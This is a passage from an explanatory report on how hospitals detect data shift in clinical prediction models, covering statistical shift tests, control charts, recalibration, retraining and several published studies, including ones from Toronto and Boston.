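If 60% of the training results were at or below 1.0 mg/dL but only 45% of this month's are, the gap at that point is 0.15. The test checks whether a gap that large could be due to chance. For two samples of n results each, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 0.19 for 100 results and 0.02 for 10,000, so a small hospital could miss a real change while a large one gets alarms about trivial differences.

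Lu and colleagues compared the US cancer population between years, with roughly 240,000 to 310,000 patients a year, using chi-squared tests, which compare categorical data. Most differences were statistically significant, but none of these had an effect size above 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital with many patients should therefore set a minimum effect size as well as a significance level.

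### Testing many features or the model's scores

Some faults don't change the distribution of any single feature. If an interface attaches laboratory results to the wrong patients, the distributions of creatinine and age stay the same, but some young patients' records will show creatinine values typical of old patients. Only a test on combinations of features can detect this.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does so by measuring how similar patients are to each other. A common choice gives two identical patients a similarity of 1 and very different ones a similarity close to 0. The test then calculates

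MMD² = average similarity within the training data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between the two

One test compares how similar new patients are to the training patients with how similar they are to each other. If the data have not changed, the two similarities are about equal and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is too large to be chance, the program shuffles patients between the two groups many times and recalculates it. The main drawbacks are that computing time grows quickly with the number of patients and that the test becomes less sensitive as features are added.

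Another approach is to train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell old records from new ones. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, such a classifier separated emergency visits in 2016–2017 from those in 2018–2023 with an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.50 is chance.

Black-box shift detection tests only the clinical model's own outputs. It can be used with any existing model, and it ignores changes in inputs that hardly affect the scores. The original theory assumes prior probability shift, in which only the prevalence of the outcome changes. If a model flags 80% of patients with the outcome and 10% of those without it, then

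share flagged = 0.8 × prevalence + 0.1 × (1 − prevalence)

If a model flags 80% of patients with a condition and 10% of those without it, it flags 17% of all patients when prevalence is 10% and 13.5% when prevalence is 5%. As long as those two rates hold, a hospital can calculate prevalence from the share of patients flagged, before any outcomes are known. If the two rates were equal, the flags would contain no information about prevalence, and *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) proves that the method can lose sensitivity as the model gets weaker. The calculation also fails when a faulty data feed changes the inputs, because the two rates then change. The share of patients flagged may still change, but it no longer gives the prevalence.

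In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two sets of small images, which they altered by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. The table shows the share of shifts each method detected.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw inputs | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
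| MMD on raw inputs | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

In experiments on image classifiers, testing the classifiers' outputs for shift worked best at every sample size. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, this method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. A fault on one ward would be similarly hard to find in data from the whole hospital. Health records may behave differently from images, and these classifiers had ten outputs to test, whereas a model that predicts whether a patient will die has only one.

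A test of the outputs can also miss a serious fault. If an error raises some patients' scores and lowers others', the overall distribution of scores may stay the same even though the model ranks patients much less accurately.

### The false-alarm problem

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A hospital that tests 200 unchanged features every day will get about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. Staff would soon stop investigating alarms, including those caused by real faults.

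The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 features, a feature triggers an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which limits false alarms to at most 5% of days, about 18 a year. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. In a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the gap between the two distributions has to be almost 1.6 times as large to trigger an alarm, and detecting the same gap takes about 2.4 times as many patients.

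The correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated, as creatinine and urea are. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* proposes adjusting the significance level to the dataset instead. Grouping the alarms by source would also help. If 30 laboratory features change on the same morning, the laboratory system is the likely cause, and staff need only one message.

No correction removes alarms about real but harmless changes. For example, influenza alters dozens of features every winter. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on single features do not account for the model's performance and can lead to unnecessary retraining.

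### The Toronto study

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues applied these methods to data from 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. They trained a neural network to predict, every 24 hours, whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. It used 91 features, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports.

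To choose a detector, the team added noise to the data or swapped features and compared how well different methods detected the changes. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) applied to the model's outputs worked best. The team used it to compare groups of patients and periods, and to track changes over time with a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. The window was close to the average stay, which was just under two weeks.

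The study examined three changes in laboratory testing. In February 2015, two hospitals replaced their troponin test with a high-sensitivity version, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, doctors began ordering fewer tests for D-dimer and for BNP (brain natriuretic peptide), which rises in heart failure. The detector found a shift in both cases.

The troponin result is consistent with a change in the troponin values, because the detector used only the predicted risks and would miss a change in an input that had little influence on them. A plot of the troponin values might well have shown the switch. The other two results show that a change in how often doctors order a test can affect a model more than a change in the test itself.

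The dates of those two changes are uncertain because the paper gives conflicting ones. It dates the BNP change to 2015 and the D-dimer change to 2018, but it also describes the fall in D-dimer tests as falling within the March 2015 to July 2016 test window and the drop in BNP tests as falling within the September 2017 to January 2019 window.

Accuracy fell in several groups of patients after both changes. AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP change, it also fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, which is surprising because BNP is a test for heart failure. Something else may have changed at that hospital at the same time, or the group may have been too small for a reliable estimate.

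The detector found no shift when the team compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. With a 14-day window, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A short window can reveal a brief change that would be averaged out over a longer period, but it contains fewer patients, so the detector is more likely to miss a small change.

The team also tested whether a detected shift was a good signal to update the model. In a simulation from March 2019 to August 2020, a program tested 1,000 patient encounters every day and updated the model if the P value was below 0.01. Updating in response to detected shifts worked better than updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. When each update trained the model for longer, the model fitted the newest patients too closely and lost some of what it had learned from earlier ones.

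The paper describes the best version as updating every 120 days with data from the previous 60. In the 2023 preprint, 120 days is instead the amount of past data used for an update, and 60 days allows for the delay before outcomes are known. Retraining on new patients requires their outcomes, although detecting a shift does not.

The reported AUROC gain of 0.44 from updating the model, compared with never changing it, is almost certainly a misprint. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain that large would mean the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups with reported figures. The other improvements in the study were 0.04 or 0.05, so the intended figure may be 0.044 or 0.04. No correction appears to have been published, and the preprint gives no figure for this gain, so its size is unknown.

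Two features of the simulation probably favoured updating. The team appears to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months in which it measured the gain. It also filled some gaps in patients' results with later values, which a live system would not have. Chance variation may also have triggered some of the updates, since 550 daily tests at the 1% level would produce five or six false alarms even if nothing had changed.

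### Does a shift in the inputs predict lost accuracy?

The preprint of the Toronto study calls a shift "harmful" if it is statistically significant, but significance only shows that the data differ. For patients aged 45 to 64, the preprint reports a "harmful" shift with no fall in AUROC.

Rabanser and colleagues found similar cases. In one, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and evaluated it on photographs from another. Their tests for shift detected the difference, but the classifier remained accurate. They even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of a famous collection of handwritten digits, mainly because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently.

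In health records, the best example is *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, in which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) predicted death within 14 days for more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Although the patient data changed, a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in the half-years up to 2021. Two of the researchers also worked on the Toronto study, which had similar patients and a similar outcome, so a gain of 0.44 from updating is even less plausible.

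Nguyen and colleagues propose D3M, a method meant to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model less accurate. It draws thousands of slightly different sets of predictions that are consistent with the training data, then counts how often each set disagrees with the model's usual predictions. D3M raises an alarm if the highest rate of disagreement is unusually large compared with the rates on held-out data from the training period. The alternative predictions should agree about familiar patients and disagree about patients unlike those in the training data.

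D3M raised fewer false alarms over the years than methods that only compare distributions. In another test, the team trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Accuracy fell, and D3M and all the other methods detected the shift. On a small heart-disease dataset, D3M's results varied widely between runs. With batches of 50 patients, it detected 69% of shifts on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, while a domain classifier detected 98%.

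D3M might also miss a retired diagnosis code, because patients with the disease would look like people without it, and the alternative predictions may all give the same wrong answer.

A shift can also worsen one measure of accuracy and not another. In the Australian study of hospital admissions, the reason for the patient's visit was one of the most influential features, and its PSI exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter from 2018 to 2023. The model's average AUROC was slightly higher than in the training years, but the average gap between predicted and observed rates rose from 0.012 to 0.047. An alarm set at a PSI of 0.25 would have correctly detected a change, but it would have been on almost continuously, so the hospital couldn't have used it to predict that the model would be at its worst in early 2022.

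Accuracy can fall for reasons other than shifted inputs. Kolla and colleagues link the Veterans score's decline both to shifts in its inputs and to the outcome becoming rarer. Concept shift, such as when an effective new treatment arrives, may occur without any change in the inputs.

### Temporal maps and distance plots

Plots can help staff identify the kind of change that has occurred. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) describe *dashi*, a free Python library that draws two kinds of plot. One is a temporal map, with dates on the horizontal axis, a feature's values or codes on the vertical axis, and colour showing how common each value was on each date. A retired code appears as a band that stops, often beside a new band that starts on the same day.

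The second kind shows how much whole months or years differ. For each pair of periods, with distributions P and Q, dashi calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance:

distance = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log₂(p/m) over all categories, where p is a category's share in the first distribution and m is its share in M. The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common. It is 0.22 for the missing rate that rose from 10% to 30%. Unlike the PSI, it can be calculated when a category is empty.

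The library then plots each period as a point, spacing the points to match these distances as closely as possible, much as one could draw a rough map from a table of distances between cities. A sudden change leaves a gap between two groups of points, a gradual change forms a line, and seasonal changes form loops.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues tried this on the notes from 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain, after a language model had converted the text into numbers. The plots showed a sharp break at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and its record-storage system. Models trained only on data from before the break did worst in later years. But a shift in the inputs can also coincide with better accuracy. The plots showed another change in March 2020, whose source the team has not identified, yet all the models did unusually well on calls from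 that year, probably because lockdown left fewer kinds of emergency to tell apart.

In an earlier study, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025), Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues tested whether such plots are related to model performance. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, the current version of the Boston database. For each of the 12 years, they trained models to predict death in hospital, then tested every model on every year.

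The team sorted the years into two groups twice, once by how similar their data were and once by how similarly the models performed. Sorting by data gave 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. Sorting by recall, the share of deaths that the model identified, gave 2008–2013 and 2014–2019 for one type of model. The team used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely the two groupings were to match this well by chance. The P value was 0.02 or 0.03 in 23 of the 24 comparisons and 0.08 in the other. The comparisons covered six measures of accuracy, two types of model and two methods of grouping the years.

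This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fisher's test assumes that the 12 years could fall into the groups in any order. Neighbouring years tend to resemble each other, so both groupings will usually split the period into an earlier and a later part. With the data split after 2014, 5 of the 11 possible performance splits would give a P value below 0.05, so two unrelated gradual trends could easily produce a significant result.

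Both groupings also reflect a single event, the switch to ICD-10, even though the team had combined the old and new codes into broad chapters. MIMIC's altered dates add an error of up to a year, and Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the break look sharper than it was. The more convincing result is that models generally did worse when trained on data from one side of the switch and tested on data from the other. The study analysed all 12 years together after the fact, so it doesn't show that the plots would have given an early warning.

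After an alarm, checking a few selected patients can help show whether the shift matters. Rabanser and colleagues use the domain classifier to find the new cases that look least like the training data, then obtain the true labels for only those cases. In their experiments, this approximated the model's accuracy well with a hundredth to a thousandth as many labelled examples as the full sample. A hospital may have to wait for these patients' outcomes, but it can compare their features with their records the same day, which may be enough to find a wrong unit or a lost code.

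## Tracking accuracy over time and updating the model

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can compare them with the model's predictions. Calibration often deteriorates first. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) tested seven kinds of model that predicted hospital-acquired kidney injury and death within 30 days among patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals. All of them continued to rank patients well, but their calibration got worse. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions.

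The simplest check is to divide the number of events by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio of 1.2 means there were 20% more events than predicted. But a ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out, such as predicted risks that are too low on one ward and too high on another, so it helps to also calculate the ratio separately for each ward and level of risk.

### Control charts

Some of the monthly variation in this ratio is due to chance. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend separating chance from real change with control charts, which hospitals already use to monitor the quality of care. A control chart plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit.

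The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is good at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up evidence from month to month:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Suppose a model's predictions for 1,000 patients a month add up to 40 deaths, and the actual number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6. Let x be the number of deaths above 40, divided by 6. The allowance k is usually half the change that the hospital wants to detect, so here it is 0.5 to detect a change of one standard deviation, or six extra deaths a month. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds 4.

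| Month | Deaths | x | Previous S + x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 43 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| February | 34 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| March | 46 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| April | 49 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| May | 46 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| June | 52 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| July | 49 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

From March to July there were 242 deaths, 21% more than the 200 predicted. A chart that judged each month separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would not have raised an alarm, because no month had more than 58 deaths. The zero in the formula stops a good month like February from offsetting later bad ones. To detect predictions that are too high, as the Veterans score's predictions were in 2020, the hospital needs a second sum with the sign of x reversed.

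A lower alarm limit detects a rise in deaths sooner but gives more false alarms. If monthly deaths vary roughly normally, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about every 28 years, but the chart takes eight months on average to detect six extra deaths a month. A limit of 2 cuts that delay to just over four months but gives a false alarm about every three years. That may be acceptable for one model, but a hospital with 20 models would get a false alarm about every two months.

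Charts detect changes much faster when outcomes arrive quickly and every patient provides a precise measurement. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts blood pressure 15 minutes ahead, with one new patient at each step. They changed the relation between the inputs and later blood pressure at step 30, and the chart raised an alarm at step 35. For slower outcomes, they suggest tracking an earlier substitute. For example, a model that predicts 30-day survival could also be checked against 5-day survival, which would reveal some problems 25 days sooner.

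The CUSUM in the table compares deaths with the model's predictions, so an influx of sicker patients won't set it off if the model accurately predicts their higher risk. A lost diagnosis code, a new disease or a change in how staff record deaths could each set it off, and the alarm doesn't distinguish between them. In the Russian models that Kopanitsa followed, missing inputs and data delays often increased before calibration worsened, so the charts of incoming data are a sensible place to start looking for the cause.

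### When a correct alert counts as a false one

Outcomes become harder to interpret once doctors act on a model's alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent deterioration in half of those 40.

| | Alerts hidden | Doctors act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
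| Events among the other 900 | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Share of events flagged | 67% | 50% |
| Events predicted | 60 | 60 |
| Events observed | 60 | 40 |

The model is just as good as before and 20 patients are better off, but every measure of its accuracy has worsened. Feng and colleagues point out that a more effective model will appear to deteriorate faster.

A hospital can do harm if it takes these figures at face value and adjusts the model to fit the new outcomes. The predicted risk of the flagged patients would then fall from 40% to 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, the alerts and the treatment they prompt would stop, and the 20 events that treatment had prevented would occur again.

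Alerts can also bias labels in the opposite direction. A nurse who sees a delirium alert may look harder for delirium and record more of it. Feng and colleagues describe an update to a delirium model in which, to avoid this bias, the people assessing patients could not see the model's predictions.

Statistically, the best solution is to withhold alerts from some patients at random and measure accuracy in that group, but this raises an ethical problem. To estimate a PPV of 40% to within ten percentage points, the hospital in the example would have to withhold alerts for about 92 flagged patients, and about 18 of them would have an event that treatment could have prevented. The alternative is to use the records of similar untreated patients to estimate what would have happened without treatment. That works only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, and continuous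 monitoring requires this to be true at every point in time. Feng and colleagues found no definitive solution in 2022, and Kopanitsa raises the same problem in 2026. Results from silent deployment avoid this problem, but they cover only the period before launch.

### Repairing the feed or switching off the model

If an input is broken, repairing the feed is the least intrusive response. It requires no new outcome data and doesn't change the model, which clinicians already know. The hospital should also recalculate current patients' scores, since the repair affects only new scores.

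If the repair will take time, the hospital can switch the model off. Feng and colleagues recommend having a process for this and for telling users how well the model is currently performing. A fall in PPV alone is not enough evidence to switch the model off. In the example above, PPV halved because the alerts worked, and switching them off would allow 20 preventable events per 1,000 patients.

It makes sense to keep a suspended model running silently if its inputs are sound. Doctors no longer act on its scores, so the hospital can measure its accuracy without the effect of treatment prompted by those scores.

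### Recalibration

If the inputs are sound and the model still ranks patients well, recalibration may be enough. It converts each old risk to a new one using two numbers that the hospital estimates from recent patients:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

Logit means the log-odds. Changing a raises or lowers every predicted risk. If an outcome's prevalence falls from 10% to 5% and nothing else changes, a is −0.75 and b is 1. Changing b corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. With a = 0 and b = 0.71, the later calibration slope of Kopanitsa's deterioration model, a prediction of 90% becomes 83% and one of 10% becomes 17%.

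As long as b is positive, recalibration leaves the order of patients unchanged, so it can't improve AUROC. Recalibration can also spread an error. If a fault lowers the scores on one ward and the hospital raises every patient's predicted risk to compensate, the other wards' scores become too high. Feng and colleagues describe a middle option, model revision, which predicts the outcome from the old score plus a few variables that are prone to change, which in this example could include the ward.

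The main advantage of recalibration is that it estimates only two numbers, which takes far less data than refitting a whole model. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) tested several ways to update a model that predicts death. Frequent recalibration did best, and its results depended least on how often the team updated the model and how much recent data they used.

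In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023), however, updating made calibration slightly worse when the event rate stayed constant. When the rate drifted, updating helped, and the choice of updating method hardly mattered.

The two results are consistent because each update adds random error, so updating is worthwhile only if the model has drifted by more than that error. In the hospital with 40 deaths a month, an estimate of a from one month's data has a standard error of about 0.16, so chance alone would often raise or lower every patient's predicted odds by 15% or more. Using a longer period reduces this error but slows the response to a real change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, used the latest 2,000 patients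 as a compromise.

A hospital can update a model on a schedule or only after an alarm. In the Toronto simulation, updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Feng and colleagues note that regular updates can also improve a model that has no detected problem, but many of the methods offer no useful guarantee that each new version will be better. Even with a guarantee about average accuracy over several years, a version could be worse for one group of patients or for several months.

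### Reweighting old records

When the mix of patients or codes has changed and there are few new records, a team can refit the model on old records, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) tried this on insurance claims from before and after the switch to ICD-10. They converted the old codes to ICD-10 and kept only the first three characters. They chose the weights so that each code was about as common in the weighted old records as in the records from October to December 2015. The weights depend only on the codes, so a hospital could calculate them before it knows the new patients' outcomes.

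Lee and colleagues tested six kinds of neural network on patients with heart disease from 2016 onward, predicting heart failure or stroke at three lead times. Reweighting improved all 36 results, but only by 0.002 to 0.020 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV over all thresholds. The models were weak. Half of the patients had the outcome, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and the predictions of heart failure a year ahead were right only about 53–55% of the time, with or without weights.

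Reweighting the old records corrects for a change in the mix of patients, but not for a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, because the old records still contain the old relation. It also can't help with a code that has no counterpart in the old data.

### Retraining on a broken feed

Retraining estimates all of the model's weights again, so it can learn new relations and use new inputs. It can also learn a fault.

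In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have heart failure. The risk of death within a year is 20% for those 100 and 5% for the rest, so 65 patients die. A model predicts this risk from the heart-failure code alone, and the code then disappears from the hospital's records.

| | Feed works | Code lost | Model retrained | Feed repaired later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk with heart failure | 20% | 5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
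| Predicted risk without it | 5% | 5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Deaths predicted (65 occur) | 65 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the heart failure code, the model predicts 15 fewer deaths than occur, and a control chart would soon show the discrepancy. Retraining or recalibrating the model would remove the discrepancy by giving every patient the average risk. Calibration would look perfect again and the chart would stop showing a problem, but the model still could not tell which patients have heart failure.

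Repairing the feed after retraining doesn't help, because the retrained model gives no weight to a code that was always absent from its training data. A late repair can also cause new errors. If a hospital retrains a model while creatinine arrives in µmol/L by mistake, the new creatinine weight will be 88.4 times smaller than the one for mg/dL. When someone restores the conversion to mg/dL, a creatinine of 5.0 mg/dL will add almost nothing to the patient's predicted risk.

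The hospital should therefore check the inputs for faults before retraining, and correct or exclude the affected records. Feng and colleagues report that many published updates relied on data selected and checked by hand. This manual work is slow, and would be hard to sustain if the hospital updated its model every month.

*A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022) notes that full refitting is usually not the first choice in clinical use, because a model fitted only to a small set of new records may learn their chance patterns. Regulators may also restrict changes to an approved model.

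### How much history to train on

Recent records are the most similar to those of future patients, but older records give a model more data, and more varied data, to learn from. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared models trained with and without older records on six sources of medical data. For each date, they trained one model on all earlier data and another on only the latest four years or months of it, then tested both on every later period.

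As models aged, those trained on all the historical data were generally more reliable than those trained only on recent data. The exception was a national dataset of 941,140 hospital patients with COVID-19, where training on recent data worked better regardless of the model's age. That dataset had few features and many patients in every period, and the disease was changing fast, so older records added little.

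In four of the other sources, a long history seems to have helped because it provided more data, since the advantage disappeared when the team cut the older data down to the size of the recent sample. But the cancer registries introduced a new set of features describing how far a tumour had spread in 1988, and withdrew it in 2003. Lung-cancer models trained only on data from after 1988 lost accuracy sharply in 2003. Models also trained on earlier patients avoided this drop, even with an equally small sample, probably because they had learned to predict survival without those features.

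A hospital that retrains its model on only the last few years of data could be vulnerable in the same way, since the model may come to depend on a feature that a future software update removes. But training on a long history can slow the model's response to a lasting change. Feng and colleagues suggest replaying past updates on stored data to decide how many years of data to use.

The study by Lee and colleagues also suggests that old records are worth keeping. A network trained on a small sample from after the code switch predicted heart failure a year ahead with an AUROC of 0.58. Adding the reweighted older records raised the AUROC to 0.66. The comparison did not include unweighted older records, so most of the gain may have come from having more patients.

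Zhou and colleagues also found that simple models can keep their accuracy better over time. For the three cancers they studied, a neural network had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, when they mixed data from all years at random. On future data, logistic regression overtook it after 4 years for lung cancer, 5 for colon cancer and 30 for breast cancer. Davis found less drift in neural networks than in regressions, but measured calibration, and in different patients. Neither study gives a general reason to prefer one type of model.

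### Training models that age more slowly

Some researchers try to make a model robust before the data change. In domain generalisation, they train it on data from several periods and encourage it to rely on patterns that hold in all of them. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) reported in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* that this and related methods had shown little or no success against temporal shift in clinical medicine. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, one such method improved on ordinary training by between 0.000 and 0.010, even though, unlike the ordinary model, it could use the first records from after the code switch.

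Guo and colleagues tested foundation models, which learn general patterns from many records and are then adapted to a particular task. They trained the models to predict the next day's medical codes from a Stanford patient's history, then froze each model and used its summary of the patient as input to a logistic regression. For comparison, they trained ordinary logistic regressions on which codes each patient had. They trained both kinds of regression on admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on patients up to 2021.

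| Outcome | AUROC lost, ordinary inputs | AUROC lost, foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay, average of later periods | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Intensive care, 2017–2021 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Readmission within 30 days, 2017–2021 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

Where accuracy clearly declined, the average loss after five to nine years was 3% with the foundation model and 7% without it. The result was reversed for readmission, and calibration was sometimes worse with the foundation model. The foundation model also received the broader category of each code, such as "other disorders of external ear" for impacted earwax, which may have helped it with specific codes that were rare in its training data.

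These models were small, with at most 42 million parameters. Their accuracy in later years improved as the team trained them on more patients, but the larger training sets also included more recent years, which may explain part of the improvement.

The latest of these methods is ADAPT, which Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, tested on suicide attempts. It starts by fitting a separate regression to each past year and to the current one. It then considers weighted averages of their coefficients as possible future models:

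β = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … + w₀β₀

β₀ holds the coefficients for the current year, and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. If a diagnosis had a coefficient of 0.4 in one old year and 1.0 now, mixtures of those two years cover every value in between. ADAPT discards mixtures that predict poorly on held-out current patients, which might rule out values below 0.7. It then calculates the model with the smallest worst-case error over the remaining mixtures. ADAPT needs only the coefficients from past years, so a hospital doesn't have to keep or share the old patient records.

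The data came from mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and covered both the switch to ICD-10 and the pandemic. The table compares ADAPT with three simpler approaches. The middle column gives the average AUROC on patients from 2020 for models trained on data up to various earlier years. The loss after eight years is relative to the amount by which a new model's AUROC exceeds 0.5.

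| Method | AUROC, same year | AUROC in 2020, older models | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 7.65% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 12.1% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | Over 17% |
| Worst case over all mixtures | 0.730 | 0.808 | 5.16% |

For a model with an AUROC of 0.85, a loss of 7.65% is about 0.03 and a loss of 12.1% is about 0.04. The method in the last row lost the least, but it started from the lowest accuracy. That method guards against every mixture, including ones that no longer fit current patients, which shows why ADAPT discards the outdated ones.

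ADAPT also maintained its performance best across the change of codes. Its AUROC on patients from 2020 was 0.869 with training data ending in 2016 and 0.863 with training data ending in 2015. On 2020 patients at Duke University's hospitals, older models from Boston had an average AUROC of 0.800 with ADAPT and 0.771 with pooling.

But ADAPT does not remove the need for updates. A pooled model with data up to 2019 reached an AUROC of 0.888 in 2020, better than the 0.863 of an ADAPT model from 2015. The team also sampled 20 patients without a suicide attempt for each patient with one and reported only AUROC, so the results don't show whether the predicted risks were accurate. The inputs were diagnosis groups defined in both code editions. If a live feed lost a code, ADAPT's regression would receive the same false zero as any other regression. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the method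 assumes future changes will resemble past ones, and that it would not be enough on its own in a new pandemic.

### Patients who lose their place after an update

An update can improve a model overall and still make it worse for some patients. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated adding laboratory results to a model that predicts, three hours after a patient arrives in an emergency department, whether the patient will be admitted. About 17% of the 78,475 visits had no laboratory results by then. They compared the updated model with one retrained on the original inputs, using a list of the 20% of patients at highest risk.

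| Model | AUROC | Admitted patients on the list | Admitted patients without results on the list | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, original inputs | 0.767 | 35.9% | 18.8% | 80.2% |
| Laboratory results added | 0.802 | 38.4% | 4.2% | 85.8% |
| Results added, separate thresholds | 0.802 | 38.1% | 18.7% | 85.0% |

The update was a success by the usual measures, but it reduced the number of admitted patients without results on the list from 167 to 38, out of about 889 in each test. For each of these patients who dropped off, the list gained about three admitted patients with results. The same thing happened at a second hospital, where the share of admitted patients without results who were on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

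Most of the loss came from an indicator of whether a patient had test results. Untested patients are less likely to be admitted, and the updated model learned this. Its predictions for them were better calibrated than the retrained model's, averaging 26.7% rather than 33.9%, compared with an actual rate of 22.7%. Checking calibration would therefore not have revealed the problem. The update also makes the model more dependent on doctors' testing habits.

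When the team froze the original model and added a term for laboratory results, untested patients kept their old ranking relative to one another. The list still included only 7.3% of the untested patients who were admitted, because tested patients moved ahead of them.

Separate thresholds worked much better. The team kept the updated scores but reserved about 6% of the list for untested patients, the same share these patients had under the retrained model. This restored their place on the list and barely worsened the overall result. The exception was untested Black patients at the first hospital, where the list included 11.7% of those admitted, compared with 14.2% under the retrained model. Setting a share also means deciding who deserves attention, and copying the old share preserves any unfairness in it.

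The study shows that simulated updates at two US academic hospitals led to missed alerts, but it does not show that patients were harmed. Admission is also partly the doctors' decision, and they may order tests because they already expect to admit someone. The effect was smaller for intensive-care admission or death, which depends more on how ill the patient is. After the update at the second hospital, a list of the 10% at highest risk included 31.2% of the untested patients who were admitted to intensive care or died, compared with 38.4% after ordinary retraining.

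## Logs, contracts and regulation

Staff can repair a feed or update a model only if they know that the data have changed, and the people who find out first often don't work on the model. The Clalit staff who introduced the new LDH kit presumably knew the date in advance, but the people monitoring the model had to trace the change from its effect on the data.

### Who can notice a change and who can act

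| Party | What it can notice first | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | A new instrument, test kit or unit | Give notice, and compare the old and new methods on the same samples |
| Record vendor | A software release that changes a field | Announce the change, and correct its own software |
| Model vendor | A fall in accuracy at several hospitals, if they share results | Test, revise or withdraw the model |
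| Hospital | Empty inputs, unmapped codes and odd scores | Repair the mapping, warn staff and switch the model off |

The laboratory and the record vendor usually know about a change before it happens, but a wrong risk score has little effect on them. The model vendor knows which inputs matter most but may not be able to see the hospital's data feed. Only the hospital deals with all three, so it makes sense for someone there to collect their notices and check them against a list of each model's inputs.

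The BEACON team had time to prepare when the University Hospital of Bern moved to a new data management system in 2024. Noori and colleagues report that the team revised the data mapping, tested the model on records from the new system and then ran it silently before the trial began.

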